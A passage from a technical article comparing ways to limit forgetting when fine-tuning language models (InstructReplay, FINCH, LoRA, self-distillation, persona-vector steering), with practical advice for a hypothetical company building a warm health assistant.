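| InstructReplay | The KL penalty applies to saved general answers | 15.5 | 2.4 | 1.6–2.2 |

Models trained with InstructReplay learned about as much as those trained with standard SFT and forgot less than a tenth as much. Standard SFT on the biomedical facts cut SmolLM3's score for following instructions from 71% to 9%, while with InstructReplay it fell only to 67.5%. The same model still lost some programming ability, solving 26 of 64 problems after training with replay, compared with 33 before.

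DFT is meant to limit damage, but it can fail. It multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already assigns to that token. An unfamiliar name with a probability of 0.01 therefore adds little to the loss, so the model learned few of the new facts. It still forgot a great deal, perhaps because the predictable parts of a terse answer, including the token that ends it early, kept most of their weight.

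InstructReplay had the best balance of learning and forgetting in all six settings. After correction for multiple comparisons, its lead over the strongest alternative was clear in the three biomedical settings but could have been chance in the three engineering ones. When training was repeated, InstructReplay beat Self-Rewrite and RAFT in 35 of 36 run-by-run comparisons, which supports the ranking.

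### Which answers to replay

To find out why replay works, Shi and colleagues moved the constraint to different text and changed who had written it:

| Text used to hold the model in place | Forgotten (pp) | Change on IFEval (pp) | IFEval answer length, as a share of the initial length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard SFT) | 28.1 | −44.9 | 0.11 |
| Domain answers | 20.6 | −43.3 | 0.19 |
| The model's own text, written without a prompt or chat format | 9.2 | −14.2 | 0.62 |
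| The public dataset's answers to general prompts | 7.5 | −7.4 | 0.74 |
| The initial model's answers, copied token by token | 3.1 | −4.0 | 0.82 |
| The initial model's answers, matching all probabilities | 2.4 | −2.6 | 0.85 |

All the variants gained between 14.0 and 15.7 points on the new facts, so learning less doesn't explain why some forgot less. Penalizing drift on the domain answers helped little, but that penalty also covered only about a tenth as many token positions. The comparison with text written without a prompt is fairer because both variants used the same amount of text. It suggests that developers need to protect the model's behavior in the kind of exchange customers will have with it.

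Replaying the dataset's answers caused more than twice as much forgetting as copying the initial model's answers to the same prompts. Replaying them lowered SmolLM3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 18 points after the engineering training and 12 after the biomedical training. The model also picked up formatting habits from the dataset, but Shi and colleagues don't think these explain the drop, because the score depends only on which of the four options is most probable.

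Copying the saved tokens worked nearly as well as matching every probability, which is useful if Halden can only upload examples to another company's fine-tuning service. It can have the initial model answer general prompts and mix those answers into the training file. Shi and colleagues average the loss within each answer, but some training programs average it over all tokens in a batch. The replayed answers would dominate training under such a program, because they contained about ten times as many tokens as the domain answers. When Shi and colleagues raised λ to 4, Qwen3-4B lost a quarter of what it had learned and forgot only slightly less.

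The experiments used models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters and only 300 training steps. The replayed prompts also resembled the tests, since both included instructions, mathematics and code. Halden can't assume that such prompts would protect answers about a child's rash, so it should also replay health questions in several registers.

Shi and colleagues didn't test tone. If the product answers are warm and the replayed answers neutral, the model may learn to be warm only when a customer mentions a product. To avoid this, Halden could have the initial model write the replay answers under a prompt that asks for warmth, then leave that prompt out of the training data. The answers would still be in the model's own words, but somebody would have to check them for any errors the prompt caused.

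### What LoRA protects

Many developers choose LoRA because it needs little compute. The title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, is the usual summary of its effects. The results of Shi and colleagues fit that description, but their rank-16 adapters reduced learning more than forgetting. They forgot about half as much as standard SFT and learned only a third as much. On the engineering facts, SmolLM3's adapter lowered the general scores by 15 points and made the model slightly worse on the new questions.

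Prashant and colleagues found a different pattern with their 200 invented authors. LoRA brought Qwen3-4B to 82.3% on questions about the authors, close to the 83.5% of standard SFT. Scores on four general tests fell by an average of 7.4 points with LoRA and 9.6 with standard SFT. But on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, accuracy fell more with LoRA, by 16.4 points compared with 13.9. Prashant and colleagues trained for up to five passes and chose the version that did best on the new facts, whereas Shi and colleagues made one pass. The extra training probably explains why Prashant and colleagues' adapters learned so much more.

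LoRA's clearer advantage is that the developer can switch the adapter off. If Halden's app sent only product questions through the adapter, the initial model would answer ordinary questions as before. The weak point would be sorting the questions, because some product questions don't name a product, such as "can I take this with my usual cold stuff".

### Slowing down when the loss is high

Prashant and colleagues' own remedy, FINCH, changes only the learning rate. With a constant learning rate η, the main term in their bound on forgetting, η · √L, is largest early in training. FINCH keeps it roughly constant by setting

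η = min(η_base / √(L̄ + ε), η_max)

where η_base is a constant the developer chooses by trial, and L̄ is a running average of the loss that gives the newest batch a weight of 0.1. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero, and η_max caps the rate once the loss becomes small. At a loss of 4, the model trains at half the base rate. At a loss of 0.25, it trains at twice the base rate, unless the cap intervenes. Unlike DFT, FINCH doesn't play down unfamiliar words within a batch, so the model still learns them.

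These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the invented authors:

| Measure | Standard SFT | Low learning rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the authors (%; 53.5 before training) | 83.5 | 65.8 | 83.3 |
| Average change on four general tests (pp) | −9.6 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| Change on TruthfulQA (pp) | −13.9 | Not reported | −2.6 |
| Change on HaluEval, recognizing invented answers (pp) | −9.8 | Not reported | +3.3 |

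FINCH prevented most of the damage without the loss of learning that came with a uniformly low learning rate. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B, whose scores on the general tests changed by an average of −1.2 points with FINCH and −9.0 with standard SFT. The average changes, summed over two models and three kinds of task, were −3.9 points for FINCH and −61.9 for standard SFT.

With FINCH, the error in the model's stated confidence (its Brier score) still rose by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 after standard SFT. Most of the tests were also multiple-choice, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments, scores on such tests hardly changed when written answers collapsed. The exception was the instruction-following test, where FINCH's scores didn't fall on this task. That is encouraging, but the training answers came from a different dataset, and nobody compared the two methods on the same data.

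The proof also does not strictly apply to the experiments, because it assumes plain gradient steps and the experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. FINCH may therefore work mainly by taking smaller steps early in training. It is easy to try, as it needs no extra data and only a few lines of code.

### Training on what the model writes itself

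Standard SFT makes the model reproduce text that somebody else wrote. With on-policy data, the model writes the text, and training adjusts only how probable its own choices are. Reinforcement learning does this with a reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, do it with example answers, using a method called SDFT:

1. The model answers a question without help. In this role it is the student.
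2. A second copy, the teacher, receives the same question along with the example answer. It doesn't write a reply. It assigns probabilities to each next token of the student's text.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the student is writing a paragraph about Halden Night Syrup and has reached "it contains". It gives "paracetamol" a probability of 0.05, while the teacher, which was given the leaflet, gives it 0.9. Their probabilities for most of the other words are probably similar, so training corrects the ingredient and leaves the rest of the paragraph much as it was. SFT on a seven-word example would also have made the student's answer shorter.

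Forgetting less thus depends on the teacher staying close to the initial model. In a test of choosing the right call to a software tool, the initial Qwen2.5-7B model succeeded on 42% of the examples, while the teacher, which was also shown an example, succeeded on all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the initial model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with standard SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) had already linked forgetting to this divergence to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT.

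SDFT also worked well for teaching facts. On questions about natural disasters of 2025, which the model couldn't have seen in pretraining, the SDFT-trained model got every detail right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%.

The result most relevant to terse answers comes from Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on medical examples that didn't show any reasoning:

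| Version | Medical accuracy (%) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.2 | 4,612 |
| After SFT | 23.5 | 3,273 |
| After SDFT | 43.7 | 4,180 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shortened the model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy on the subject it was trained on. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) kept most of the reasoning length and improved accuracy.

SDFT did much worse in the comparison by Shi and colleagues, where it learned 8.5 points and forgot 14.2. Model size probably explains part of this. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT was worse than SFT for a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion, because a small teacher makes poor use of the example. Shenfeld and colleagues also typically trained for four passes when teaching facts, whereas Shi and colleagues trained for one. A teacher given a very short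 example may also favour short answers.

Writing new answers during training takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student can also copy phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text…" when the customer hasn't supplied any text. Shenfeld and colleagues prevented this by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens. For Halden, that fix could also remove a sympathetic opening, since it appears in the same place. Shenfeld and colleagues also warn that SDFT struggles when the developer wants a fundamental change in how the model writes, so it seems better suited to product facts than to a new house style.

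Researchers disagree about how reliable self-distillation is. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) reported that a related method, SDPO, learned a programming task with a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. SFT on the teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more, which suggests that the student needs to practise on its own text. But *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) found that SDPO sometimes collapsed, and that it forgot more than GRPO in continual post-training, where a model has to keep its old abilities as it learns new material.

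Wang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to a loop in which teacher and student reinforce each other's quirks. Similarly, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training became unstable when they used the current student as its own teacher. A teacher that changed slowly avoided the problem in their experiments. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) notes that earlier analyses left open how the hints given to the teacher affect what the student learns. On-policy data doesn't guarantee that training will avoid side effects, so Halden should monitor results on the ordinary test questions throughout.

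### Keeping tone out of the weights

If warm training answers lower accuracy, Halden can train only on plain, correct answers and add the warmth when the assistant runs, most easily with a system prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this can still lower accuracy somewhat, but the developer can change the prompt in a minute, without retraining, and compare accuracy with and without it.

Adding tone in a second pass separates it from content more strictly. The model first writes a plain answer, a program or a person checks it, and another model call rewrites it in a warm tone. The answer-then-format procedure, which works the same way, rarely lowered accuracy. But a warm rewrite changes more words than a conversion to bullets, so it has more chances to alter a fact.

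Shi and colleagues' rewritten training answers give a rough idea of that risk. In the sample they checked, 14 of 192 rewrites had lost a number, and 5 of the 48 with units had not kept a number together with its unit. In RAFT, which also used a 27-billion-parameter model, only 3 rewrites had lost a number and only 1 had not kept a number with its unit. However, one RAFT answer gained a range of "30% to 50%" that wasn't in the source. A check for missing numbers would not catch that, so Halden's program should also look for added numbers.

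A safer version leaves the checked text unchanged. The second call reads the customer's message and the finished answer, then writes only an opening sentence, which the app places above the answer. The opening could still mislead (for example, "Good thinking!" above a warning), but a short sentence is easy to check, and adding it can't change a dose given in the answer.

With access to a model's internal state, the developer can also control a trait directly. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, had models answer the same questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to avoid it. They averaged the models' internal activations, the numbers that a layer computes for each token, over each set of answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, that represents the trait. Steering adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

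new activation = old activation + α · v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The traits studied most closely were malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Steering against a trait after fine-tuning reduced it, but strong steering also lowered MMLU scores. Adding the unwanted direction during training and removing it afterwards preserved those scores better. Inoculation prompting follows similar reasoning but uses an instruction instead of an added direction.

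Halden would want to subtract sycophancy and keep warmth, which is difficult if the two directions overlap. Suppose both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5. Subtracting two units of sycophancy then also removes one unit of warmth. The developer can avoid this by first subtracting half the warmth direction from the sycophancy direction, but the corrected direction may be less effective against sycophancy. Fein and colleagues also found side effects when they removed a similar direction from reward models, which is another reason for caution.

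### Choosing a method

The choice depends on which answers got worse and how much of the model the developer can reach:

| Problem | Method to try | Access needed | Extra cost | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers become short after training on facts | InstructReplay | Weights and training program | 9,600 saved answers; twice as many examples per step | Tested only on small models |
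| The same, on a hosted fine-tuning service | Mix in the initial model's own general answers | Uploading examples | Many more training tokens | Long answers may outweigh the new facts |
| Old facts get worse and no general prompts are available | FINCH | Training program | Trial runs to choose the base rate | Written answers need separate tests |
| A reasoning model stops reasoning at length | SDFT | Weights and training program | 2.5 times the computation, four times the time | Weak below about 7 billion parameters |
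| Ordinary answers must not change at all | A LoRA adapter that the app switches on for product questions | Weights, or a host that allows switching | A program to sort the questions | Some product questions don't name a product |
| Warm training lowers accuracy | A system prompt, then a separately written opening if accuracy still falls | Any model | A longer prompt, or a second call | The opening can contradict the answer |
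| The model agrees with mistaken customers | Steering against sycophancy | Internal activations | Finding the direction and testing its strength | It may reduce warmth or general accuracy |
| Fine-tuning has already damaged the model | Return to the initial model, or train further on its responses to general prompts | A saved copy; weights for further training | Another training run | In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, further training restored only part of the loss |
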